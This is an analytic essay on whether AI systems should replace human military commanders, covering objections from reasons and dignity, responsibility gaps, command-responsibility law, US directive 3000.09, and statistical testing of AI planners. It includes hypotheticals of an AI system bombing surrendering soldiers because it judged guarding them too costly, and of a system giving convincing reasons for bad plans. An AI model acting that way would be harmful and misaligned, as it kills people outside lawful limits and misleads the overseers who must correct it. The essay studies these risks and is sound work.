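The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that those who decide to kill in war should do so for the right reasons, and that a machine can't act for reasons at all. A soldier who enlists because he enjoys killing might shoot only lawful targets, just as a conscientious soldier would, but most people would still feel that something was wrong with sending him. On this view, a machine's decision to kill has a moral defect even when it is correct.

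Pfaff illustrates the idea with John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers messages in Chinese by looking up the characters in a rule book. His answers might be perfect, but he doesn't understand them and so can't intend what they mean.

Filler replies that weapons have never needed intentions. A rifle doesn't intend to kill, and the relevant intention belongs to the person who authorises its use. This is a good reply for a missile, and also for planning software that only advises, since the brigade commander can judge that the crossing is worth the harm and order the software's plan for that reason. The reply is weaker when the software replaces her. The legislators who installed the system may have had an excellent reason, such as saving lives, but none of them considered the mill beside the bridge or the eleven people sheltering in its cellar.

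Headquarters does much of the weighing of expected civilian deaths against military advantage, so if it matters that decisions to kill are made for the right reasons, it matters in planning, even though a plan is further from the killing than a weapon is. Under a machine commander, a human gunner might still pull the trigger and be able to refuse, but the gunner rarely knows why a target matters. Replacing the commander therefore largely takes the weighing away from people, while an autonomous gun under a human commander can leave it with a person.

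The defect seems to matter less than a large difference in harm. Suppose one colonel orders a crossing after agonising over the people in the mill, and another orders the same crossing because he wants a medal. The second colonel is the worse man, but the people in the mill are in the same danger. If a machine's plan would kill 10 civilians and a conscientious colonel's plan 30, with the same military result, choosing the colonel's plan would mean 20 more people died so that somebody could decide for the right reasons, which would be hard to justify to them. When two plans are expected to do about the same harm, the reasons behind them could more plausibly settle the choice.

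People can also spare an enemy whom the law allows them to kill. Olsthoorn recalls that in the First World War the writer Robert Graves decided not to shoot an enemy soldier who was bathing. A commander can show mercy on a larger scale by letting a beaten battalion escape. A system that only maximised a score would do so only if the escape served its objectives or its designers had given mercy some weight. Olsthoorn also reports the counterargument that such restraint can prolong a war and so increase suffering.

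### The objection from dignity

A related objection concerns what is owed to the person killed. Pfaff describes the version by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who draws on Kant. Sparrow argues that people owe one another respect even in war, so anyone who takes a life must do it knowing that the target is a person, and for reasons that take account of what that person is owed. On this view, a machine can't have that relationship with anyone. Filler reports that many people share the feeling behind the objection. They see a death at human hands as tragic, but when an algorithm processes a person for killing, they see an indignity as well.

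Paul Scharre, who writes on autonomous weapons, replies that combatants have never owed their enemies a dignified death. Pfaff thinks this misses the point, which is how the killer regards the victim rather than how horrible the death is. He draws a comparison with a court, where a machine judge might take in more facts than a human one but couldn't ask itself what it would have done in the defendant's place. A human judge can also discover during the trial that something nobody had thought of is relevant.

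Pfaff wrote this in 2020, but current language models can respond to pleas that nobody foresaw. If the town's mayor asked for two hours to move hospital patients, a planning system built on a language model might well change its plan. Philosophers would still disagree about whether the system was showing respect or only acting as a respectful commander would.

Sparrow recognises that software leaves the relation between people intact if a human still decides to kill or to act on the software's output. His objection therefore applies to replacing commanders with AI, but not to AI that only makes recommendations. But human planning often falls short of the same standard. An officer who estimates that a barrage will kill 30 civilians doesn't know any of them. If respect requires attention to each person, most modern campaigns lack it. If it requires only a decision-maker who is capable of such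 attention, a human commander qualifies, but the civilians gain very little from the requirement.

Pfaff takes another idea of respect from the philosopher Applbaum. If a general rule sometimes benefits a person and never harms him, those who follow it can count as acting for his sake. A system that killed fewer people by mistake and put nobody in more danger would pass this test. But Simpson's point that surprising plans shift risk from some soldiers to others applies to civilians too. Suppose everyone in the town would have a 2% chance of being killed under human command. The system's plan cuts this to 0.2% on the east bank but raises it to 3% on the west bank. If the two banks have equal populations, the average risk falls to 1.6%.

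Before anyone knows where the fighting will be, the rule "follow the system" lowers everyone's risk. Once the system has chosen a plan, people on the west bank are worse off than they would have been under a human commander. They might accept this as bad luck if any district could have been the unlucky one. But if the system regularly sends the danger to poor districts because it has worse data about them, the rule was never to the advantage of the people who live there.

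Simpson and Müller (2015) argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that the crucial moral question about autonomous weapons is whether they redistribute risk fairly, and that some will. As Simpson later summarises the standard, an army with such weapons must pose less risk to non-combatants than it would without them, and as little as the technology allows. It may not make its own soldiers safer by putting people who aren't legitimate targets in more danger.

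This standard applies more easily to planning than the objections about reasons and dignity do, because a plan largely determines who is put in danger, whether a person or a machine writes it. Pfaff adds that a government shouldn't use a system on enemy territory if it wouldn't use it on its own in similar conditions, a test it could apply before any war. To test a machine commander, the government would ask whether it would let the machine plan the recapture of one of the country's own towns, with its own citizens in the mill.

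## Who answers for a machine's decisions

A brigade commander answers to her superiors for her orders, and a court can try her if she breaks the law. Suppose an army replaces her with an AI system. The system picks up radio signals from a mill, classifies them as coming from an enemy artillery observer, and orders the guns to fire. The signals actually came from eleven civilians in the mill's cellar who were calling for help, and the shelling kills them all.

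Responsibility for these deaths can mean several things. It can mean having caused them, as the system, the guns and the radio all did. A falling tree can also cause a death, but it isn't guilty of it. Responsibility can also mean being answerable, which is having to explain what happened and try to put it right. A defence minister may be answerable for a mistake she knew nothing about.

Devitt (2022) holds that people deserve blame only if they contributed significantly to the harm through some fault, such as malice, recklessness (foreseeing the harm and doing nothing to prevent it) or negligence (not considering that harm was likely). They must also have known the situation, had the power to change the outcome and been free to choose. Legal liability differs from blame. A manufacturer may have to pay for damage from a defective product even if it took every reasonable care. A soldier who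 enjoys killing, on the other hand, may never break a law.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

When a machine causes harm, people usually hold either its operator or its manufacturer responsible. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that this is fair because one of them had control. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who uses it as directed accepts responsibility for the results. A man who burns his house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

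Machines that learn don't fit this arrangement, because their behaviour depends partly on experience that neither the maker nor the operator could predict. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns from its own pictures which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't steer it there, and the programmer's method may have been sound.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Nothing has malfunctioned. Put together, the two papers give this argument:

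1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose what to do about them.
2. The people who design and use a sufficiently autonomous machine don't have that control over its particular decisions.
3. The machine can't bear responsibility either, because nobody can punish something that can't suffer.
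4. So nobody is responsible for the harm that its decisions cause.
5. It is wrong to fight by a method that regularly kills people without anyone being responsible for their deaths.

Therefore it is wrong to fight with such machines.

In the mill case, the designer didn't choose the target, the officer who put the system in charge didn't know about it, and punishing the software would be pointless. Matthias stops at the fourth step. He thinks society can't realistically give up learning machines, so it must find a way to deal with the gap in morality and law.

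Sparrow defends the fifth premise as a matter of respect. He argues that we treat people like vermin if nobody accepts responsibility for killing them, and that their families are entitled to know who is responsible for the killing and the reasons for it. He accepts that every war includes some accidents that are nobody's fault, but he objects to methods of fighting that typically leave nobody at fault.

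Requiring a human to approve each order may not solve the problem of who is responsible. Sparrow gives the case of a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark other aircraft as friend or foe. If the display marks a friendly aircraft as a foe and the pilot shoots it down, it is doubtful whether the pilot is responsible. A commander who approves fire on a map symbol that an AI has labelled "artillery observer" is in much the same position.

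The second premise is the most doubtful. An officer who fires a long-range gun knows that some shells will land in the wrong place, and she is responsible when they do. Sparrow considers this comparison but thinks it fails for machines that choose their own targets, because the officer would then answer for choices that weren't hers. But she did choose to rely on a machine she knew would sometimes be wrong. An inquiry can ask whether that risk was reasonable even if nobody could have predicted the attack on the mill.

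Many of Matthias's examples also involve machines that keep learning while people use them. An army can instead test one version of a planning system and forbid changes to it without new tests. That version might still surprise its users, but the tests would give them evidence of how often it goes wrong.

### Following the attack back to people

Several people made choices that led to the attack, and each of them could be at fault or not:

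| | To blame if | Not to blame if |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | She knew that civilians use radios but trained the system only on military signals | She included civilian signals, or warned the army that the system couldn't recognise them |
| Tester | He skipped the hard cases or hid failures | He ran every test that a careful tester would have run |
| Authorising official | She approved the system despite a high error rate, or for a task nobody had tested | She had good evidence that it would kill fewer civilians than human commanders would |
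| Deploying officer | He ignored a report of civilians in the mill, or used the system outside its approved conditions | He followed the army's guidance and had no warning |
| State | Its leaders set low standards or rushed the system into service | Its leaders set reasonable standards and enforced them |

When the system replaces the brigade commander, the deploying officer is whoever put it in charge of the brigade, perhaps the division's commander. Commanders are already in a similar position. The Cove, an Australian Army professional journal, notes that they must exercise command responsibility for AI target recommendations from systems they didn't build. The deploying officer can question a human brigade commander about her reasons, but he may have no practical way to examine how a system classifies radio signals.

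Everything in the right-hand column could be true at once. Eleven people would then be dead although nobody had done anything wrong. The state would still be answerable. It could investigate, explain the error to the families, compensate them and have the system corrected without finding anyone to blame.

### Harms that may be nobody's fault

Simpson and Müller think that such cases are possible but don't make the technology wrong to use. They compare weapons with bridges. Suppose a bridge meets every reasonable standard but collapses after rain so heavy that it comes only once in 300 years. The engineers aren't to blame, because the money needed to make the bridge strong enough would have done more good elsewhere.

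They make a similar point about the malaria drug mefloquine. Suppose the accepted standard is that no more than one patient in 1,000 should hallucinate. If mefloquine meets that standard, the company that sells it is still responsible for the hallucinations the drug causes but may not be blameworthy.

Matthias writes that even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, we still don't know who is responsible when one goes wrong. He is right that we can't identify a culprit for the attack on the mill from an error rate. But the rate can help an inquiry judge whether the official who approved the system took a reasonable risk, which the inquiry would need to know before blaming her.

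In war, the error rate may be uncertain. Suppose an army accepts one wrongful attack in 1,000, but its system's true rate is two in 1,000. The system would still have a 37% chance of carrying out 500 attacks without a wrongful one (0.998⁵⁰⁰). After the attack on the mill, investigators might be unable to tell whether the system's error rate was higher than the army had promised or the people in the cellar were unlucky.

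Simpson applies this reasoning to planning systems. He argues that when an army approves one, much of the responsibility for its decisions moves from commanders to the people and institutions that test, approve and regulate it. A commander who follows the army's guidance deserves neither blame if the system's plan turns out badly nor praise if it turns out well. Simpson expects the loss of heroic commanders to change armies profoundly.

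Military commanders stay responsible for what they delegate, and Filler applies this principle to AI. He points out that under US Navy regulations, a captain is responsible for her ship even if it collides with another while she is asleep. Part of his disagreement with Simpson disappears if we separate being answerable from deserving blame. The captain may have to explain the collision and lose her command without deserving as much blame as someone who caused it deliberately. But Simpson and Filler still disagree about a commander who accepts an approved system's plan without examining it. Simpson thinks she may be doing her duty, whereas Filler thinks she has failed in it.

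Simpson describes who ought to be held responsible, but an army that investigates itself may blame someone else because that is more convenient. Devitt expects society to punish the operators of AI systems while the people who build and deploy the systems face little accountability. She calls these operators "cooked apples" because they are good people whom the army has put in a position where they can't decide well, unlike "bad apples", who commit war crimes on purpose. Simpson agrees that it would be exploitative to have a soldier approve attacks faster than she can judge them, just so that the military could blame her for the mistakes.

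### Shared responsibility and better records

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, rejects Sparrow's conclusion, arguing that armies already distribute responsibility through the chain of command. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, makes a similar case using the crimes of Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq. Green and others from his platoon raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl near Mahmudiyah, and Green also killed her parents and her six-year-old sister. Before the murders, he had written on an army mental health form that his only interest was killing Iraqis, but his superiors kept him on duty.

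Schieman argues that Green's superiors share the blame, although this doesn't reduce Green's own. By the same reasoning, anyone who gives a machine the power to kill has to judge whether it is fit for the task. This would apply to a division commander who had seen the planning system confuse civilian and military radios in exercises but left it in charge.

But Green's superiors had clear warnings, and a well-tested system may give none. A human killer can also be guilty of the killing itself, while the people behind a machine may be guilty only of failing to prevent it. Sharing responsibility among more people doesn't create blame if each of them acted reasonably.

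Replacing commanders also removes people from the chain of command that Schulzke relies on. If a system takes over one brigade, the division commander can still watch what it does. If systems take over the brigades, the divisions and the corps above them, the nearest human superior may be hundreds of kilometres away and responsible for a hundred thousand soldiers. He is far less likely to know that the mill exists, let alone that people are sheltering in it.

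Software can leave investigators better records than human commanders can. Filler points out that human decisions under stress are also hard to reconstruct, because they depend on fear, fatigue and unreliable memories. An AI system can log the information it used and the options it rejected. Filler distinguishes this "traceability" from accountability, because a log is only evidence and somebody still has to answer for what it shows.

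Investigators could also repeat a machine's decision, which they can't do with a colonel's. If the army had saved the software version and all its inputs, engineers could rerun the decision to attack the mill 1,000 times. Suppose the system ordered fire in 900 runs. Almost any test with a civilian radio would have exposed the problem, so the testers may have been negligent. If it ordered fire in only two runs, even careful testers could easily have missed the problem. Engineers could also remove the radio signals and see whether the order changed. However, the army would usually control the records and the software, so outsiders would need a legal right to see them.

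### When a superior is guilty of a crime

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, already makes military commanders criminally responsible for some crimes they didn't commit themselves. The crimes must be committed by forces under the commander's effective control and result from her failure to control those forces properly. She must have known, or should have known in the circumstances, that the forces were committing the crimes or were about to. She must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable steps within her power to prevent or punish the crimes or report them to the proper authorities.

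This rule doesn't fit the mill well. War crimes generally require intent and knowledge, and the Court can try only human beings. If the gunners honestly believed they were firing at an enemy observer, no subordinate has committed a crime for which a superior could share responsibility. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, therefore discuss adapting command responsibility and the law on accessories to cases involving AI. Under an adapted rule, a court might treat the system's act as if a soldier had committed it knowingly, and then consider what the superior knew and could have done. A superior who had received no warning might still be innocent.

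Oimann and Salatino (2024), in *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*, compare the theory of command responsibility with psychological evidence about the people who would have to exercise it. They find that the theory appears sound but raises serious concerns in practice. They don't think these concerns rule it out altogether, but they want the ethical debate to take more account of empirical evidence.

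Article 28 relies on a superior to notice trouble and step in, and automation bias makes that harder. A division commander who has come to trust the system might overlook a warning that a court would later say he should have noticed. Punishing him would mean punishing a weakness the army could have predicted when it gave him the job, but excusing him would leave the supervision with little purpose. An army could make supervision more realistic by limiting how many systems each officer oversees and recording how much time he has for each decision, but this would sacrifice some of the speed it bought the systems for.

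### Whether the law requires human judgment

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive. Article 51 forbids attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The United States hasn't ratified the Protocol, but it accepts this rule, known as proportionality, as a binding rule of war.

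Lawyers judge such decisions by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. So the eleven deaths don't by themselves prove that the attack on the mill was illegal. If the attackers had skipped a feasible check of who was in the mill, the attack would have broken Article 57 even if every shell had missed. The test also sets no exact number of civilians an army may risk for a bridge. Reasonable commanders can disagree about that, and the law excludes only judgments that no reasonable commander could defend.

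The law judges the decision rather than its outcome, so a system that kills few civilians may still break it. It is less clear whether a human has to do the verifying and weighing. One argument for requiring a human is that "those who plan or decide" can only mean people, since only people have legal duties. Filler adds that proportionality involves values with no common measure, so it can't be reduced completely to calculation. For example, software can estimate the damage to a shrine, but not what its loss would mean to the people who worship there.

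However, the Protocol never says that a person must weigh every attack individually. It was written when there was no reason to discuss machines that could do so. A commander might therefore meet her duties by putting a system in charge if she has good reason to expect it to verify targets and limit harm better than her staff would. If the system really is better at verification, the duty to do "everything feasible" may even require her to use it.

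This second argument is most convincing when a person approves a narrow task, such as destroying enemy rocket launchers in an empty valley for the next two hours. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders make such decisions in advance, as patients do in an advance care directive, which says how doctors should treat them if they become unable to decide. Commanders would first study the system's behaviour in simulations, slowing down fast decisions to examine them, and then set out what it may do.

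The argument is much weaker for a system that commands a brigade through a whole campaign. The official who approved it never considered the people in the mill, and judged only that the system would usually weigh such things well. If the law requires a person to judge each attack, replacing the commander is illegal unless someone else makes that judgment.

Governments haven't clearly settled the question. According to Khachatryan, writing for the Center for International Policy, a UN General Assembly resolution of December 2024 affirms that the laws of war apply at every stage in the life of a military AI system and calls for safeguards to preserve human judgment and control. But General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind states, and people could exercise judgment at some stage without judging each attack.

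### What the US directive covers

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human to approve every attack. Those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before the military develops them and again before it fields them.

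The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A program that gives a commander three plans for a river crossing doesn't meet this definition. Neither does one that orders human gunners to fire on a mill, because the gunners engage the target. Software that finds and ranks targets for a weapon might fall under the directive's rules for semi-autonomous weapons, which also concern weapons rather than command.

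Under the 2023 definition, an army could therefore replace a brigade commander with software without creating an autonomous weapon. If the software sent its orders directly to armed drones, the combined system would probably count as an autonomous weapon. In both cases, the software would make the same decision and the people in the mill would be in the same danger. A revised directive would cover both cases only if it widened the definition or added rules for systems that give orders to people.

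### How much accountability is worth

Suppose human commanders in a long war cause 40 wrongful deaths a year, and a court can try someone for each of them. An AI system would cause 25, but nobody would be to blame for them. An army that kept its human commanders to preserve accountability would be accepting 15 more wrongful deaths in the first year.

When human commanders make honest mistakes, there is often nobody to put on trial. In 2015, an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, because it concluded that nobody had intended to attack a hospital. A fair comparison of human and AI command therefore has to recognize that both leave some deaths unpunished.

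Trials may still save lives by deterring others or revealing what went wrong. Suppose these effects reduce wrongful deaths under human command by 10% a year, while the AI system never improves. Human commanders would cause fewer deaths a year than the system from the sixth year onwards (40 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 24). After 11 years, they would also have caused slightly fewer in total, about 274 against 275. So accountability could be worth the extra deaths at first, but only in a long war and only if the system didn't improve.

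But an army can learn from mistakes without finding a culprit. Air accident investigators look for causes rather than guilt, partly because people who fear punishment hide their errors. Engineers can correct a fault in a planning system for every brigade at once, while putting one colonel on trial influences other colonels only by example. If the system also improved by 10% a year, human commanders would never catch up with it.

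Deterrence is harder to replace, because the threat of prison can't make software more careful. It can still affect the people who build, test and approve the software. Without that threat, a leader who wanted a massacre could install a system with loose limits on killing civilians and then blame the machine. Filler warns that an algorithm can become a "synthetic scapegoat". To prevent this, the law would have to punish people for hiding test results, ignoring warnings or setting limits that they know will lead to unlawful killings, even if they never choose a target.

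Punishment may also matter for its own sake, because wrongdoers deserve it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses the objection that after a machine kills wrongly, there is no appropriate person or thing to punish. But if everyone involved in the attack on the mill acted reasonably, no guilty person has escaped punishment. Convicting the division's commander anyway would be an injustice to him on top of the eleven deaths, which is why Sparrow himself rejects that solution. It would also be strange to prefer 40 wrongful deaths to 25 because someone deserved prison for more of the 40.

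Sparrow could reply that responsibility is a condition of fighting justly, so no number of lives saved can make up for its absence. But some of what he thinks an army owes the dead and their families doesn't depend on punishment. Before using a system, a government could name an official who will answer for the system's decisions. After the attack on the mill, she could meet the families, explain why the army had trusted the system, publish the investigation and arrange compensation. But if they asked, she would have to say that no person had decided that destroying the mill was worth the risk to anyone inside.

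## What a justified replacement would have to show

An army could treat the six premises as conditions for a particular system to meet, and decide before testing which results would count as failure:

| Premise | What the system would have to do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Some decisions are objectively better | Produce plans that rank first under every set of weights that the responsible leaders will defend | The ranking changes with the leader |
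| 2. AI finds missing information better | Raise decisive facts that nobody listed in advance, using no more scouts than the staff | It misses the damaged pier, or spends its scouts on false alarms |
| 3. AI chooses better plans | Pick plans that do better when two sides fight them out | Its plans are workable but no better than the commander's |
| 4. The superiority holds in war | Keep its lead on new problems, with bad data, against an enemy who has studied it | The lead shrinks to nothing |
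| 5. A human decision loses the gain | Do better alone than in any practical arrangement with people | A commander with a veto does as well |
| 6. Whoever decides better should decide | Get its authority from a lawful body, under limits that people can enforce | Nobody can name who approved it, or stop it |

A system has to meet all six, because a high score on one doesn't make up for failing another.

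### The best team, not an unaided staff

Under the fifth condition, the army should compare the software alone with a commander and staff who use it. Suppose a staff working without AI makes good decisions in 70 of 100 cases, a commander and staff with the software in 88, and the software alone in 90. Replacement seems to gain 20 good decisions over the unaided staff, but giving the commander the software gains 18 of those, so removing her adds only 2.

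*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions. Combining them helped when the people alone were better than the AI and hurt when the AI alone was better.

A much larger update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), found the same pattern. Across 1,955 results, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. In the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

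This supports premise 5 wherever the software outperforms the human. But it is an average over very different tasks and systems, and about 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. An army could therefore test several ways of teaming a commander with the system, such as letting her overrule it only when she has information it lacks, and compare the best team with the system alone.

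### Four different decisions

Armies never hand over "command" all at once, and they already divide authority by level. The Strategy Bridge's *Warbot Ethics* points out that it would be unwise to let a lieutenant use nuclear weapons and useless to make the president approve every rifle shot. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, add that a system may perform some functions autonomously without being autonomous as a whole. The conditions therefore apply to one function at a time, and the answers differ greatly:

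| | Routing fuel trucks | Defending a ship against missiles | A brigade attack | Widening a war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Hours | Seconds | Often a day or more | Usually days |
| Comparable cases for testing | Thousands | Many, with test targets | Few | Almost none |
| Agreement on the aim | High | High | Partial | The aim is the question |
| Cost of waiting for a human | Small | Possibly the ship | Usually small | Usually small |
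| Worst likely mistake | A convoy lost in an ambush | An airliner shot down | A brigade or a town destroyed | Nuclear war |

Fuel routing is a good candidate for automation because results arrive daily and most mistakes are small enough to learn from. Automating it would mostly save labour. But someone would still have to watch for patterns that the records can't show, as when convoy software in Iraq wrongly classified an abandoned road as safe.

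Missile defence is the best case for premise 5. Simpson describes the Phalanx, a ship's gun that engages missiles between 5.5 and 1.5 kilometres away, either with an operator's approval or by itself. A missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses that band in about 13 seconds, so an operator who took half that time to decide could lose the ship.

The brigade attack fits neither description, because it has few precedents and the commander has time to think. No number of trials would qualify a system to decide whether to widen a war, because the people responsible would still be deciding what the war is for.

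Whether a decision counts as command depends on its level as well as its function. Choosing the road for a fuel convoy is routine work. But if a division has enough fuel for only one of its two brigades, choosing which one gets it is a command decision, because it determines which brigade can attack.

Reliability also depends on conditions. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* gives the example of a rifle, which jams less often in a temperate forest than in a swamp or a sandy desert. An army that had tested an AI planner on open plains would have to test it again before using it in a city.

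### A fair trial

Existing tests gave one side prepared data and graded plans without playing them out. A better trial for the brigade's function would fix the software version and choose the staffs before umpires wrote the problems, so that neither side could practise on them. Each problem would go to a staff with ordinary tools, a staff with the best AI assistance, and the system alone.

All three groups would receive the same raw reports at the same moment. If engineers had to clean up a spreadsheet before the software could read it, their hours would count as planning time. The groups would submit plans in the same format, and clerks would retype them to hide the software's style, so that graders could judge the plans without knowing who wrote them. The umpires would then play out every plan against an opponent.

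That opponent should be free to do anything a real enemy could. The opponent should also have a copy of the system for some weeks beforehand and a strong incentive to beat it. War on the Rocks warns that an enemy can mislead a headquarters with decoy formations and spoofed signals without touching its software. It also lists severed network links and the loss of a section chief mid-crisis among the shocks a headquarters must survive. Umpires could impose each of these in a random share of the operations and compare how far each group's results fell.

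The article proposes that the Pentagon turn one headquarters into a testbed for smaller, AI-assisted staffs. The testbed could supply the middle group in this trial, but it wouldn't test replacement, because the commander would still make decisions about risk.

The results should list civilian deaths by district and describe every disaster separately. Averages from a short trial can miss rare disasters. Suppose the assisted staff loses 10 soldiers in each operation. The system usually loses 8, but in one operation in 1,000 it loses the whole brigade of 4,000, so its true average is about 12. A trial of 200 operations has an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of containing no such disaster, and the system would then appear to save two lives per operation.

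### How many trials are enough

Comparing the system with the best team also requires a longer trial, because the difference is smaller. The formula that gave about 200 operations per group for telling 90% from 80% gives about 3,800 for telling 90% from 88%. Giving every group the same problems would reduce the number somewhat.

Rare disasters need a different calculation. If a system fails at rate p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

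(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when p is small

If an AI commander completes 200 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the army needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. These figures come from dividing 3 by the number of trials. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

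Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that zero detected events doesn't mean zero risk, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. A military trial that didn't track civilians would record no civilian deaths. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 300 of the 3,000 operations were river crossings at night, the bound for those would be 1 in 100.

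A single failure makes the test much longer:

| Failures seen | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |

A system that fails on average once in 3,000 operations is three times as reliable as the standard requires, but it still has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

All these figures assume that each trial is an independent sample of what the system will face. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that this assumption can make claims about reliability extremely optimistic. Suppose the army runs 100 operations on each of 30 maps, and the system's one serious flaw appears only on maps with a dam. If none of the 30 has a dam, repeating the runs cannot expose the flaw. For that flaw, the 3,000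 runs count as only 30 trials, which gives a bound of about 10%.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), by the same researchers, finds that a perfect test record can sometimes justify less confidence than one with a few failures. This could happen, for example, if a perfect record suggests that the tests were too much alike.

### What wars and simulators can supply

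Wars don't supply 3,000 comparable trials. The *Interstate War Battle dataset (1823–2003)* (Min, 2021) lists 1,708 battles in 97 wars between states. Even if one system had commanded in all of them without a disaster, its record would only show a failure rate below about 1 in 570. The battles range from the Franco-Spanish War of 1823 to the invasion of Iraq in 2003, so most would be poor evidence about command in a war with drones and jammers.

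Min's book *Words of War* counts as battles only clashes between organised state forces over a contested strategic objective, and notes that no such data can capture all the fighting. There have been many more brigade operations than battles in this sense, but the records are often too poor to use for grading decisions. For example, historians' estimates of casualties at the battle of Tuyutí, in the Paraguayan War, range from 7,000 to 16,000.

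The same calculation applies to self-driving cars, whose makers have far more data. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show a rate of no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That distance is 3 divided by the rate. *Driving to Safety*, the RAND study by Kalra and Paddock that is the source of that figure, concludes that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence of safety.

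Simulation is the obvious substitute. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers it feasible to test a complete system this way if developers can be highly confident that the simulation is realistic, and adds that good earlier evidence of reliability can reduce the amount of testing needed. A simulator can run the same river crossing 10,000 times, with the bridge intact or damaged and the mayor's warning arriving early or late. Simulation is very good at finding failures, because a plan that shells a hospital in a simulation is faulty even if the river is modeled inaccurately.

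A clean record is much harder to interpret. Suppose the simulator gets something important wrong in 1 of every 100 real operations. The system could fail in every one of those, so the bound on its real failure rate is roughly:

3/n + 0.01

Three million simulated runs without a failure would lower the bound on the AI's failure rate in the simulator to one in a million, but they wouldn't reduce the error from differences between the simulator and real combat. After that, the army would learn more by improving the simulator than by running it again. It could use the simulator to predict the results of field exercises, then correct it where the predictions were wrong. Exercises can't reveal everything an enemy will do, so for a brigade attack this error may never become small.

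### Limits on the risk to civilians

A system could pass such a trial by moving danger from soldiers to civilians. Simpson and Müller's standard for autonomous weapons would rule this out if applied to planning. It requires that the machines leave non-combatants at less risk than an all-human force would, and that this risk be as low as is technologically feasible.

Their argument starts from an example by the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 of them can expect to die. A government can choose among these policies, the last two of which Simpson and Müller added:

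| Policy | Who faces what risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | Everyone faces 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | 19 million face 1 in 19 million, and 1 million face 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
| G | 10 million face none, and 10 million face 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| H | Everyone faces 1 in 2 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E but makes a million people five times as likely to die as before. Those people could reasonably object that the government has sacrificed them for others. Policy G is also unequal, but it leaves nobody worse off than before. Simpson and Müller think using machines in war can resemble G by keeping the army's own soldiers out of danger and making the enemy's civilians safer than before. They argue that Policy H, which would be fairer, isn't available because those civilians face some risk whatever the army does.

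A planning system that lowered total risk but raised it for one district would resemble F. An army therefore has to check the first limit for each group of civilians its plans affect, not only for the country as a whole.

The second limit again requires comparing the system with the best team. Suppose the civilians' risk is 3% under an unaided staff, 2% under the system alone and 1% under a commander who uses it. The system easily passes the first limit but fails the second, because the army has a feasible way to halve the risk. Unless the need for speed rules out a human decision, the army would then owe it to the civilians to keep the commander.

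Simpson and Müller present these limits as necessary but not sufficient. They accept, for example, that machines which spare a country's soldiers might make its leaders too ready to go to war.

### Approval, suspension and people in reserve

Someone with lawful authority also has to set the weights. A defence minister could approve a range for the value of a civilian's life, rather than one exact number, and let the system issue an order only if its plan ranks first throughout that range. In the earlier example, the ranking of Plans A and B reversed when the weight on civilian deaths was 1. If the approved range ran from 0.5 to 3, the system would have to pass that choice to a person.

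A named official should approve one version of the software for one function and one kind of environment. The approval should lapse when engineers change the software or when the enemy's methods change enough to make the trials unrepresentative. Simpson and Müller compare this to drug licensing, where regulators approve a type of product rather than each pill. The comparison suits copies of a planner, but drug regulators don't have to account for an adversary trying to make the product fail.

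*Controlling Command* (Giordano and Annett, 2026) says that systems which explain their reasoning clearly should be authorised for combat use. A clear explanation would help an inquiry, but it can't replace the trials, because a system can give a convincing reason for a bad plan.

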